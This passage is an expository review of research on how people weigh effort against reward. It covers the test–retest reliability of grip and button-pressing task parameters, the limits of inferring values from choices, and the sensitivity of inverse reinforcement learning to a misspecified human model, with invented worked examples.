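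The grip task measures how hard people work, not which offers they accept. The researchers' model assumes that people choose the effort u that gives the best balance of benefit and cost. The cost of an effort on trial t of N is

cost = Kc × (1 + Kf × t/N) × u²

Kc is the weight on effort, Kf is how much that weight grows over the session, and Ki is the weight on money.

Four of the six main parameters correlated above 0.5 between visits. The researchers also simulated choices from known parameter values, fitted the model to those choices, and correlated the fitted values with the true ones. These simulations help show how much of the remaining disagreement between visits was measurement noise. If the correlation in the simulations is r, the two visits should correlate at about r² if nobody has changed. The third column below uses this rule.

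| Parameter | Match in simulations (r) | Retest correlation expected if nobody changes (r²) | Actual retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of rewards, preference tasks | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Value of efforts, preference tasks | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Weight on money, grip task | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Weight on effort, grip task | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Growth of effort cost over the session, grip task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

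Estimates of the last parameter are mostly noise even in simulations, so a low retest correlation is weak evidence about whether people changed. The reward measures come close to the best agreement between visits that the tasks allow. Both effort measures fall well short of it, which suggests that people's attitudes to effort changed more over the four weeks than their attitudes to reward. Jaffré and colleagues' model comparison supports this for the grip task, where the best model allowed the two effort-related weights to differ between visits but kept the weight on money the same.

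But the differences in people's parameters between visits may not all reflect real change. The simulations assume that the model describes people correctly, and any error in the model would add noise that the simulations leave out. If tiredness or low mood were responsible, changes in people's fatigue and mood scores between visits should have predicted changes in their parameters, but they did not. The parameters were also no more reliable than simple averages of people's responses.

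People who rated imagined efforts, such as climbing stairs or doing paperwork, as more unpleasant did not reliably put more weight on effort when they squeezed a handle (the correlation was −0.18, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance). The corresponding correlation for reward was −0.11. Each task measures something reasonably stable, but the two don't seem to measure the same thing.

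### Questionnaires and the EEfRT

Scores on the EEfRT, the button-pressing task, are also reliable within a single session. Ohmann and colleagues compared the two halves of a session and found that the share of hard choices had a reliability of 0.90 in a sample of 120 people and 0.87 in a second sample of 394.

Scores meant to isolate reward sensitivity were much less reliable. One such score, the share of hard choices when the reward is high minus the share when it is medium, had a reliability of only about 0.4 in both samples, because the subtraction removes much of what is stable about the person and keeps the noise in both shares. It is therefore harder to determine why people refuse than to measure how often they do.

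Earlier studies had reported that people who describe themselves as strongly drawn to rewards choose the hard task more often, at least when the chance of winning is low, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.36 on the EEfRT and a modified version. Ohmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 in their smaller sample, which was not reliable, and −0.02 in their larger one. The smaller sample also showed several other links between personality and choices, but none they retested held up in the larger one. For example, the correlation between a questionnaire on sensitivity to punishment and one of the difference scores fell from 0.24 to 0.04.

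Measurement noise can't explain the lack of correlation with reward. Given the reliability of the questionnaire (0.74) and of the choices on low-probability trials (0.81), a true correlation of 0.3 should appear as about 0.23. The observed correlation in 394 people was −0.02, which makes a true correlation of 0.3 very unlikely.

The questionnaire and the task probably measure different things. On a questionnaire, people describe what they are generally like, while their choices in the EEfRT partly reflect strategy. Two measures may agree more closely when both rely on self-report. In Jaffré and colleagues' study, people with more fatigue rated imagined efforts as more unpleasant (an absolute correlation of 0.47), but no questionnaire reliably predicted their behaviour in the grip task.

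Apathy may be an exception, since it predicted fewer effortful choices in studies by Le Heron and colleagues, Mehrhof and Nord, and Hewitt. The relationship was still modest. In Le Heron and colleagues' study, patients' scores for getting started on daily activities correlated at 0.37 with how many offers they accepted, which accounts for about 14% of the variation.

### How much is trait, state or noise

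In Hewitt and colleagues' study, about three-quarters to four-fifths of the variation between people in overall willingness to choose hard options at a single session was stable over two weeks. The rest was a mixture of noise and real change from day to day. The EEfRT's reliability within a session suggests that noise alone accounts for about a tenth of the variation in a measure of this kind.

In Jaffré and colleagues' data, separate weights on effort were less stable than weights on reward. About half of the variation in effort weights lasted four weeks, about a fifth was noise, and up to a third was change in the person or error in the model. For reward weights, about 70% was stable and at most an eighth was change. These shares come from healthy volunteers and may differ in patients, whose motivation can rise and fall with their illness or medication.

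The stable part of a person's score may not be a trait. Two to four weeks is short compared with an episode of depression, which can last for months, so a stable score may reflect a long-lasting state. It may also reflect a habit specific to the task, which would explain why a person's score can be so repeatable on one task yet predict so little about their choices on another.

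## What can be inferred about a person's values from the effort they accept

In most of the studies so far, researchers knew what reward they were offering and used people's choices to find out how much effort lowered its value. In ordinary life, people often see the effort and want to infer the value. For example, a charity sees how far someone will run to raise money and wants to know how much the runner cares about the cause. A preference learner is a person or computer program that infers what someone values from their choices.

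An observer inferring a person's preferences from their choices must estimate how much the person values the reward, how much they mind the effort, and how consistently they choose (β). The choices show how the first two compare, but not the size of either. To learn how large each is, the observer needs to see other kinds of choices or assume something about the person.

### Choices without noise

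The subjective value of an offer is SV = v − c, where v is the value of the reward to the person and c is how much the required effort lowers that value. We assume for now that people always pick the option with the higher subjective value. If the alternative is to do nothing and get nothing, a person accepts an offer whenever v is greater than c.

Replacing v and c with their squares leaves every decision the same, because for positive numbers v² is greater than c² exactly when v is greater than c. The person accepts when v is 5 and c is 4, and also when v is 25 and c is 16, although the margin is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second. Any other function that always turns a larger number into a larger number would also leave the decisions unchanged if the observer applied it to both v and c.

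Choices between two offers reveal more about a person's values than decisions to accept or reject a single offer. Suppose one offer has a reward worth 10 to her and requires effort that lowers its value by 6, while the other has a reward worth 5 and requires no effort. The subjective values are 4 and 5, so she picks the easy offer. If the reward values and the reductions for effort were squared before subtracting, the subjective values would be 64 and 25, and she would pick the hard offer. Her choice therefore rules out the squared version.

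Any increasing function of a person's utility (the economists' term for subjective value) explains the same choices, because applying it to the overall value of each option does not change which option ranks higher (Krishnamurthy, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*). Krishnamurthy therefore recommends reporting the whole set of utility functions that fit the data instead of a single best estimate.

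This ambiguity makes it harder to tell whether effort subtracts from a reward or scales it. The exponential curve, SV = M × e^(−kE), scales the reward. Its logarithm, ln(M) − kE, subtracts a fixed amount per unit of effort from a value of money that rises more and more slowly as the amount grows. Taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers, so the two formulas predict the same noiseless choices. An observer who doesn't know how someone values money could not tell them apart from any number of such choices.

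### What noise adds

Because real choices are noisy, an observer can use how often someone accepts an offer to infer how strongly they prefer it. Under the softmax rule, someone who accepts an offer 95% of the time must prefer it more strongly than someone whose choices are equally noisy but who accepts it 60% of the time. Squaring subjective values or taking their logarithms would change these probabilities.

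However, β only multiplies the difference in subjective value, so if the observer multiplies both v and c by ten and divides β by ten, the probabilities stay the same. Someone with v = 5, c = 4 and β = 1 accepts an offer 73% of the time, and so does someone with v = 50, c = 40 and β = 0.1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the general formula, in which choice depends only on value divided by the scale of the noise. The survey covers economics and inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour.

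The data can therefore determine the ratios between values and costs but not their absolute sizes, so researchers choose a scale by convention. The three-parameter formula used in the studies of depression in effect sets β to 1, and the weights on money and effort that Jaffré and colleagues fitted are meaningful only relative to each other or to something else the model holds fixed.

There is little reason to believe that everyone's choices are equally consistent, though an observer could fix the scale by assuming so. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute the noise to things the chooser knows and the observer does not. A low β could then mean that a person has a sore hand on some days rather than that she chooses carelessly.

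A constant can also be moved from one term of the formula to another without changing the predicted choices. If having to get started lowers the subjective value of every offer by 2 units, whatever the force required, a person will choose as if resting were worth 2 units more. The low acceptance bias that Valton and colleagues found in people with current or past depression could therefore reflect a stronger aversion to starting or a greater liking for rest.

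### Money as a yardstick

If the rewards are known sums of money, and each extra penny is worth the same to the person, v is the sum offered. This fixes the scale, so the observer can express the cost of effort in money.

In principle, two acceptance rates are enough to estimate how much money offsets an effort for a person. Suppose she accepts a certain grip 27% of the time for 30p and 73% of the time for 50p. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds of accepting are β × (M − c), where M is the sum offered and c is the sum that would just offset the effort, both in pence. The log-odds are about −1 at 30p and +1 at 50p. They rise by 2 over 20 pence, so β is 0.1 per penny, and they are zero at 40p, so c is 40p. In practice, an observer needs many choices at each sum, because a rate based on a few trials could be well off.

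The 40p measures the grip relative to money, so it could be high because the grip is unpleasant or because 40p means little to her. If each extra penny is worth less than the last, as the M^0.8 curve implies, the calculation also has to include that curve.

### Two people who make the same choices

Ann and Bea can raise money for a charity by climbing stairs. Ann values each pound the charity receives at 20p of her own money, and climbing a flight of stairs is as bad for her as losing £1. Bea values each pound the charity receives at 60p of her own money, but climbing a flight is as bad for her as losing £3. Ann's β is 3 per pound of her own money and Bea's is 1 per pound of hers. All the numbers are invented.

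| Offer | Ann's SV | Bea's SV | Chance that Ann accepts | Chance that Bea accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 to the charity for 1 flight | £1 | £3 | 95% | 95% |
| £10 for 2 flights | £0 | £0 | 50% | 50% |
| £10 for 3 flights | −£1 | −£3 | 5% | 5% |
| £20 for 3 flights | £1 | £3 | 95% | 95% |

Bea's margins are three times as large as Ann's, but her choices follow them a third as closely, so the two women behave identically. More offers of the same kind would not help an observer tell them apart. An observer who assumed that everyone would pay £1 to avoid a flight of stairs would conclude that both women value a pound for the charity at 20p, which is a third of the right figure for Bea. An observer who assumed that both value it at 60p would conclude that Ann dislikes stairs three times as much as she does.

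The observer needs a choice that includes something else both women value. One option is to pay them for climbing. Offered £2 for herself to climb one flight, Ann would accept 95% of the time and Bea 27%. Another is to leave out the stairs and let each woman choose between £10 for the charity and £4 for herself. Ann would nearly always take the £4, and Bea would choose the £10 donation 88% of the time. Either test is enough if the model is right, because the earlier choices have shown that, for both women, the effort of one flight cancels out the value of a £5 donation.

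Even then, the answer is in pounds. If Bea is much richer than Ann, £3 may matter no more to her than £1 does to Ann, so the stairs may be equally unpleasant for both. Choices show how much of one thing a person will give up for another. To judge which woman suffers more on the stairs, the observer has to assume how much a pound matters to each.

The rates of exchange are often enough to predict choices. Rawat and Rust describe work by Barnes and colleagues at Google, who used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. A program can suggest a good route by estimating how much extra distance someone will accept to avoid a hill, without measuring how bad hills feel to them. The difference between Ann and Bea matters when the observer wants to know how much someone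 cares about a goal, or to predict their choices when a different cost or reward is involved.

### Effort spent for another reason

The observer may also be wrong about what the effort is for. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an imaginary diner who takes a longer route than necessary to a vegetarian café. She might enjoy the walk, or she might be avoiding a doughnut shop where she knows she would give in to temptation. In the second case, the extra walking would be stronger evidence of how much doughnuts tempt her than of how much she values the café.

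Evans and colleagues showed people routes like this and asked them to rate several explanations. The participants had already seen the diner choose the café twice, and they rated avoiding temptation as the most plausible reason for the detour. In another version, a noodle shop on the map was closed, and the diner might have been walking there without knowing this. The researchers wrote a program that calculates the probability of each explanation, allowing for different preferences, beliefs and amounts of noise. Several explanations often remain plausible after only a few choices.

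### When both value and cost are unknown

Economists face an extreme version of the same problem when they study attention. In their models, a person decides how carefully to study a situation before acting. More careful study leads to better choices but is a burden, much like the mental effort in an N-back task.

Krishnamurthy describes a test of whether someone's choices fit such a model. An analyst observes the person in at least two settings with different rewards. The choices fit the model if, given what the person seems to have known, no other action would have brought a larger reward, and if the person could not have gained more in total by swapping the amounts of attention between settings.

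An analyst who knows either the rewards or the costs of attention can use this test to work out which values of the other are possible. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) similarly shows that an analyst who knows the cost function can work out a person's utility function from their choices, except for a term that is the same for every action.

If we know neither how much a person values each outcome nor how much effort attention takes, we can explain any data by assuming that all outcomes are equally good and attention takes no effort. Every action is then tied for best, so no choice counts as a mistake. Krishnamurthy rules out this explanation by requiring each comparison in the test to come out by some minimum margin, which excludes ties. The test still doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is true.

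If people can break ties however they like, an observer could say that the charity, the stairs and the money all mean nothing to Ann, and no pattern of choices would prove this wrong. The softmax rule, which treats choices as noisy, predicts that someone who is indifferent accepts every offer half the time. Ann accepts some offers 95% of the time and others 5%, so under this rule an observer can infer that she cares about something, although the scale of her values remains unknown.

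### An observer who learns from choices

Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, modelled how a person might work out someone else's attitude to effort by watching them choose. In their formula, the subjective value of a reward R is

SV = R − αE / (1 − E)

where E is the grip force as a share of the person's maximum and α (alpha) measures how much the person minds effort. For a grip at half of maximum force, E / (1 − E) is 1, so α is the cost of that grip in euros. The table compares this cost with a parabola that gives the same cost at half force.

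| Force | αE / (1 − E), with α = €4 | kE², with k = €16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of maximum | €0.44 | €0.16 |
| 50% | €4 | €4 |
| 80% | €16 | €10.24 |
| 90% | €36 | €12.96 |
| 99% | €396 | €15.68 |

Both curves get steeper as the force rises, but in Devaine and Daunizeau's formula the effort cost grows without limit as the force approaches the maximum. Taken literally, the formula implies that nobody would squeeze at full strength for any sum. That is doubtful, since people squeeze as hard as they can during calibration with only encouragement as a reward. The formula also can't describe offers above 100% of measured maximum, which Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues used in their study of Parkinson's disease. This mattered little in the experiment the formula was used for, which stopped at 90%.

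The observer assumes that the other person follows the softmax rule and tries to estimate both α and β. Before seeing any choices, she has a prior belief, meaning a best guess about each number and a degree of uncertainty around it. After each choice she updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

new belief in (α, β) ∝ old belief in (α, β) × probability of the observed choice, given α and β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior probability of each possible pair of numbers by the probability of the choice given that pair, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

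In an invented example, a stranger turns down €15 for a grip at half of maximum force and takes €5 for no effort instead. An observer considers only two values of α, €4 for an ordinary person and €16 for a very lazy one, and two values of β, 1 per euro for consistent choices and 0.1 per euro for noisy ones. At first she thinks there is a 5% chance that the stranger is very lazy and, independently, a 20% chance that his choices are noisy.

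| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of refusing if true | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and consistent | 76% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary and noisy | 19% | 35% | 58.3% |
| Very lazy and consistent | 4% | 99.8% | 34.5% |
| Very lazy and noisy | 1% | 65% | 5.6% |

The refusal makes it more likely that the stranger is lazy, but the most likely explanation is that he is an ordinary person who made a noisy choice. The more the observer believes his choices are noisy, the less she learns from the next one. A refusal is about 400 times as likely from a very lazy person as from an ordinary one if the stranger is consistent, but less than twice as likely if he is noisy.

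In this example, a second refusal of the same offer would raise the belief that he is very lazy to 65%. Devaine and Daunizeau's learner estimates α and β over a continuous range and moves more slowly towards extreme values. They simulated it observing 40 choices by people with different attitudes. When a person's α was close to the learner's starting guess, the estimate followed the true value closely. For people whose α was further from that guess, the estimate levelled off and the learner increasingly attributed the choices to noise. A very lazy person therefore appeared moderately lazy and erratic, and an unusually hard-working person also appeared closer to average.

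Some of the levelling off may come from the offers, which the simulation paired at random. If someone refuses almost every offer, their choices show only that α is above a certain level.

The estimates of a learner with a vaguer prior level off later but vary more from one set of 40 choices to another. With so little data, a fairly confident prior can produce better predictions on average, even though it leads to inaccurate estimates for unusual people.

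### People guessing other people's choices

Devaine and Daunizeau then tested whether people learn in this way. Their 56 participants made 40 choices about effort, 40 about delay and 40 about risk. In the effort choices, they picked either a small payment for gripping at 10% of maximum force or up to €35 for gripping at up to 90%, and then made the grip they had chosen.

Next, participants predicted the choices of a "previous participant", actually a computer program, and saw after each guess whether they were right. The experimenters paid them for accuracy. The program had the same α as the participant in one condition, a clearly different α in another, and the same α with added noise in a third. The experimenters chose offers that made the program take the low-effort option half the time in every condition, so participants could not succeed just by learning how often it refused. Finally,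 participants faced their own original choices again.

In their first five guesses, participants were more accurate when the program was like them than when it wasn't. By the last five, the difference had disappeared. They seem to have first assumed that the stranger shared their attitude and then corrected the assumption. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate how much others resemble us the false-consensus effect. When the researchers fitted the learning model to the guesses about effort, participants' own α accounted for 29% of the variation in their starting guesses about the stranger's.

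Devaine and Daunizeau argue that this starting point is reasonable. In their model, everyone's attitude to effort is an estimate of the best way to behave in an environment they share, so a person's own attitude is evidence about what others will have concluded. Two equations follow, where w and λ are numbers between 0 and 1:

starting guess about the other person = w × own attitude + (1 − w) × average attitude

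change in own attitude = λ × (final estimate of the other person − starting guess)

The weight w is larger when people learn their attitudes mostly from experience rather than from inborn expectations. The second equation predicts an influence effect, in which someone who discovers that a stranger is lazier than expected becomes a little lazier too.

The experiment found this effect, but the evidence for it is weaker, especially for effort. The gap between participants' own α and their final estimate of the stranger's explained 27% of the variation in how much their attitude to risk changed, but only 6% of the variation for effort. A participant's original α is used to calculate both the gap and the change, so measurement error alone could produce a correlation. An analysis that allowed for this still found an influence for all three costs.

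However, participants who were initially most averse to the costs became less averse even after predicting a program that shared their attitude. Some of the change was therefore probably a drift back towards the average, which is common when people with extreme scores are measured twice. Only 19% of participants noticed that their attitudes had changed, so if the influence is real, asking people would usually not reveal it.

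Participants learned to predict the programs' choices with about 85% accuracy, but this doesn't mean that they had separated the cost of effort from the value of money. The programs all valued a euro equally, and α expresses the cost of effort in euros. A real stranger who refused hard grips might have been lazy or already had plenty of money, and participants could have predicted the choices equally well in either case.

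### Judging how much effort someone made

Participants in that experiment saw the force each offer required. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually has to estimate E as well, and people's estimates of E depend on more than the effort itself.

People seem to judge others' mental effort mainly by how long the work takes. Székely and Michael (2023), in *Perceiving others' cognitive effort through movement*, asked 462 people to watch recordings of a partner solving captchas, the blurred strings of letters that websites use to tell people from programs, and to rate how much effort each one had taken. Viewers saw only asterisks appearing one by one, and a computer algorithm controlled the timing.

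When the researchers kept the number of characters the same, viewers rated slower solutions as more effortful. When they kept the time the same and doubled the number of characters, the ratings did not change reliably overall. Viewers never saw the captchas, so they had little other evidence of effort, and time is often a sensible guide. But someone may take longer because she is distracted or less skilled, so an observer who relies on time will underestimate the effort of a fast worker.

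People also use the reward as a clue to how much effort someone made. In *Judgments of effort exerted by others are influenced by received rewards* (Rollwage, Pannach and colleagues, 2020), pairs of people took turns pushing a ball up a virtual ramp by pressing two keys as fast as possible, while the partner watched the ball and heard a beep for each press. On most trials, both then saw how much the player had earned, and each rated the player's effort without seeing the other's rating. Harder trials paid more on average, but the exact sum varied at random.

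Among trials of equal difficulty, people gave higher effort ratings when the reward was larger. Raising the reward by one standard deviation raised ratings of their own effort by 0.10 standard deviations and ratings of their partner's by 0.15. The analysis covers 51 people and excludes 11 others whose ratings did not follow the difficulty of the task.

Rollwage and colleagues explain the ratings as a weighted average of two estimates, one from the key presses and the time taken, and the other from the reward:

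rated effort = (1 − w) × estimate from performance + w × estimate from reward

The weight w on the reward is larger when the reward is the more reliable clue. It averaged 0.43 when people rated their own effort and 0.46 when they rated their partner's, which they could not feel. This formula fitted better than one that ignored the reward. But for ratings of a partner, a simple average of the two estimates fitted almost as well, so the evidence that people weigh the clues by their reliability is stronger for their own effort.

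Using the reward to judge effort made sense in this task because harder trials offered larger rewards. It would mislead an observer where rewards have little to do with effort. It also causes a problem for a preference learner, who counts the reward twice, once as the person's reason for working and once as evidence of how hard the person worked.

Suppose two people each accept work that requires an effort of 0.5, one for £10 and the other for £4. With linear costs, the first person's k must be below 20 (10 / 0.5) and the second's below 8 (4 / 0.5). If the pay leads an observer to judge the efforts as 0.6 and 0.4, the limits become about 17 and 10. The observer then credits the well-paid person with more willingness to work than the choice shows, and the badly paid person with less. The errors go in these directions whenever two people work equally hard and an observer takes higher pay as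 a sign of greater effort.

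## What happens when the assumed cost curve is wrong, and what to assume instead

Even if we know exactly how hard someone worked for a reward, we need a cost curve to estimate what it was worth to them. Several curves can fit the same few choices but give very different estimates when the effort or the stakes change.

### Three learners who agree about one choice

Suppose three preference learners all infer that a woman values a reward of 10 that requires full effort as much as a reward of 5 that requires none. The first assumes the linear curve that scales the reward (k = 0.5), the second the hyperbola (k = 1), and the third the parabola that subtracts from the reward (k = 5).

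They then see her pass up a free sum S to work for a goal whose value they don't know. Each learner calculates the smallest reward M that would justify her choice:

- linear: M = S / (1 − 0.5E)
- hyperbolic: M = S × (1 + E)
- parabolic: M = S + 5E²

| Free sum passed up | Effort | Linear | Hyperbolic | Parabolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
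| 20 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| 5 | 2 | no reward is enough | 15 | 25 |

The learners agree in the first row because they used that choice to fit their curves, and they still roughly agree at an effort of 0.6. At full effort, though, when she passes up 20, two of them infer that the goal is worth at least 40 to her, and the third infers at least 25. The gap between these estimates is S − 5, where S is the stake she passes up, so it grows as the stakes rise. For stakes below 5, the error reverses and the third learner's estimate is the higher one.

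The two models disagree about large stakes because one scales the reward by effort and the other subtracts a cost from it. The shape of the curve isn't the cause, since a parabola that scales the reward would also give 40, and a straight line that subtracts would also give 25. The shape matters more at low and moderate effort. If she passes up a reward of 5 to pursue a goal that takes an effort of 0.2, the goal must be worth at least 6 to her under the hyperbolic model, but only at least 5.2 under the parabolic one.

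The last row shows what can happen when the effort leaves the fitted range. In the 2017 study by Chong and colleagues, the hardest grip was 33% of maximum force, so a grip at 66% would count as an effort of 2. Under the linear learner's model, no reward could justify that grip, so if she does it anyway, the model can explain her choice only as noise.

### Using one person's discount rate for another

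A learner can also assume the right shape of curve but the wrong k for the person. For example, the Oxford rowers minded gripping less than the non-athletes did. Suppose, in round numbers, that a learner uses the non-athletes' average k of 8 to interpret a rower whose k is 5. If the rower passes up an effortless reward of 5 for a full-effort task, the learner concludes that the task's reward is worth at least 13 to him, although 10 would have been enough. With a curve that subtracts, this error is 3 however large the rewards are. With a hyperbola and discount rates of 1 for the rower and 1.6 for the non-athletes, the error is also 3 when he passes up 5, but it is 12 when he passes up 20.

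Using the average k for everyone spreads the error across people but doesn't remove it. A learner who does this will underrate how much a goal matters to people who find the work unusually hard, such as those who are ill.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. In the inverse version, the program observes someone else's behaviour and infers their reward function, a rule that gives each action or situation a number for how much that person wants it.

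To do this, the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people act given what they want. The usual one is noisy rationality, which extends the softmax rule to sequences of actions:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the total reward the person can expect if they take the action and act well afterwards. The learner searches for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable, much as effort researchers search for k and β. A single choice about effort is the simplest case, with no later decisions.

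*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An algorithm that infers her preferences on the assumption that she overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing all night. The mistake would not be apparent from the result. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, a wrong behavioural model can still yield a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own.

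### How much a small error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the behavioural model needs to be. They first proved that when actions vary continuously, as force does, a nearly correct model can still lead to a very wrong estimate of the reward. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

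Hong and colleagues' construction can be adapted to a handgrip. A learner sees a woman squeeze once, at 43.17% of maximum force. She behaves as the learner's model assumes, except for one quirk. If she cares nothing for the reward, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to squeeze within a tiny band around 43.17%. The band is so narrow that her behaviour as a whole hardly differs from the model's predictions. But the best explanation for this squeeze is that she cares nothing for the reward, and a learner who doesn't know about the quirk will miss it. Real people don't have quirks that match whatever data a learner happens to collect, and Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

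They also proved that the error is limited under a condition called strong log-concavity:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model

The model's error is how badly its probabilities predict the person's real behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability bends downwards, with a curvature of at least c, as the reward changes. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Under this condition, halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward error.

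For a single offer under the softmax rule, the curvature is β²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of accepting. It is 0.25β² for an offer that the person accepts half the time and about 0.05β² for one accepted 95% of the time, so the guarantee is about five times weaker for the second offer. In this simple case, choices depend only on the difference between the value of the reward and the cost of the effort, so a learner who overstates the cost by 3 also overstates the value by 3.

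Hong and colleagues tested the limit on simulated people with various biases and on ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing computer game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and the learner had to infer from their flying where the landing pad was. The researchers started with a model of near-perfect play, and the learner's error shrank as they gradually mixed in the players' actual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had only one unknown number to find, and the "human" was a program that the researchers had trained to imitate the pooled recordings of all ten players.

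Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object that two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank actions in opposite ways, for example if one gives work a value of 0.01 and the other −0.01. They therefore measure how differently two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1.

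On this measure, they proved that noisy rationality can't guarantee a small error in the reward, however small the error in the observed behaviour. For example, a person who accepts 50.1% of offers because she very slightly prefers work to rest behaves almost identically to one who accepts 49.9% because she very slightly prefers rest, yet their preferences are opposite. In this example, mistaking one for the other would do little harm to either, since they hardly care.

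Their result about patience is more worrying. If the learner's discount rate for delay is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which is a very large error on this scale. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about the outcomes of actions. When people act over many steps, many different reward functions explain the same behaviour, and which ones depends on the assumed discount rate.

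These proofs don't cover effort. In a one-off choice, a small error in k leads to a small error in the inferred reward, as with the rower. The risk of a large error is probably greater for learners who infer a whole reward function from a long series of actions, because they could assign some unknown reward or cost to every step.

In a noisy-rationality model, an error in β only rescales the reward function. But if a learner assumes a cost of effort and adds it back to find the value of a goal, the same error can change how the goals rank. Suppose a woman accepts work for one charity 73% of the time, at an effort cost of 4, and for another 50% of the time, at a cost of 5. If β is 1, she values both charities at 5. A learner who assumes that β is 0.5 will infer values of 6 and 5, and one who assumes that β is 2 will infer 4.5 and 5, so the two learners will disagree about which charity she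 values more.

Hong and colleagues' limit applies to the average error under a condition that may not hold, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so both can be right. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner might avoid some of the worst cases by ruling out implausible reward functions, as long as it doesn't rule out the true one. An obvious restriction would be to assume that more effort never makes an offer better, but even that is false for people who value a thing more because they worked for it.

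### Why noise is a poor stand-in for cost

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness or undue optimism, and scored a learning algorithm on how much probability it assigned to their true reward function. When the algorithm assumed these people were noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the biases themselves.

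When the learner knew the bias, it could often infer what biased people valued more easily than what perfectly rational people valued. In a driving simulation, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap however much it valued speed, while one that planned only three steps ahead overtook if it valued speed enough. The learner gained about half of the information it was missing by watching the three-step driver, and almost none by watching the seven-step driver.

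Effort costs can also help a learner work out how much a person values rewards. If she doesn't mind effort at all, she accepts every offer, and the learner can tell only that she values the rewards at more than nothing. If she does mind it, the amount of effort at which she starts refusing each reward shows how much she values it.

Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often outperformed one that assumed noisy rationality. This suggests that assuming a rough effort cost is better than assuming none, although their simulations didn't include effort.

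Noisy rationality also treats all mistakes alike, even though some come from the mental effort of planning. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) simulated agents that could look between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with several exits. A model that estimated how far each agent could plan predicted its next move 44% of the time, against 20% for noisy rationality, which assigned all the agents about the same β. A large advantage was expected, because the agents followed the researchers' own model. On human data, including chess games, their approach did at least as well as noisy rationality. A low β doesn't capture the possibility that someone walks to a nearby exit because the route to one they prefer is too hard to work out.

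Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, finds a similar problem when people compare two options, such as two answers from a chatbot, and judging them takes effort. The answers may look equally good because they are, or because the difference is hard to spot. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing an option are

default tendency + attention × difference in value

This closely resembles the acceptance bias and sensitivities in effort studies, except that attention can differ from one pair to the next. Xing proves that one can't generally separate the three terms using choices alone.

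Suppose (the numbers are invented) that A is better than B and B is better than C. People pick A over B 55% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The gap between A and C is the largest but also the hardest to see, so they pick A over C only 55% of the time. Most people choose the better option in every pair. But if each pair comes up 100 times, B is chosen 118 times and A 110 times, so the standard method, which gives each option one score, ranks B above A, and collecting more choices would not correct this.

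### One cost function for everyone?

If people share a cost function, a learner doesn't need to estimate one for each person. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared function in recordings of 15 people who pointed at a vertical bar from five starting postures, 20 times each. They assumed that people minimise a weighted sum of seven costs, including energy and joint acceleration, and that the weights change during the movement. They then predicted shoulder and elbow angles.

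| Weights fitted | Average error across the five postures |
|---|---|
| separately for each person and posture | 9.7° |
| once for each person | 12.5° |
| once for everyone | 12.5° |
| older model with constant weights | 15.7° |

Mehrdad and colleagues report a lower average error for the shared function, 11.17 degrees, and a 27% improvement over the older model. But they also give 11.17 degrees for the version fitted once per person and for a single posture in the most detailed version, so the figure is probably a copying mistake. The errors they list for each posture imply an improvement of about 20%.

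The shared function still did as well as separate functions for each person. Joint acceleration had the most weight and energy had little influence. However, the researchers didn't test the function on anyone outside the 15. More importantly, these people had no reward to weigh and couldn't refuse. The study is about how people move once they have decided to, and people could move alike and still differ widely in how much reward they want for moving.

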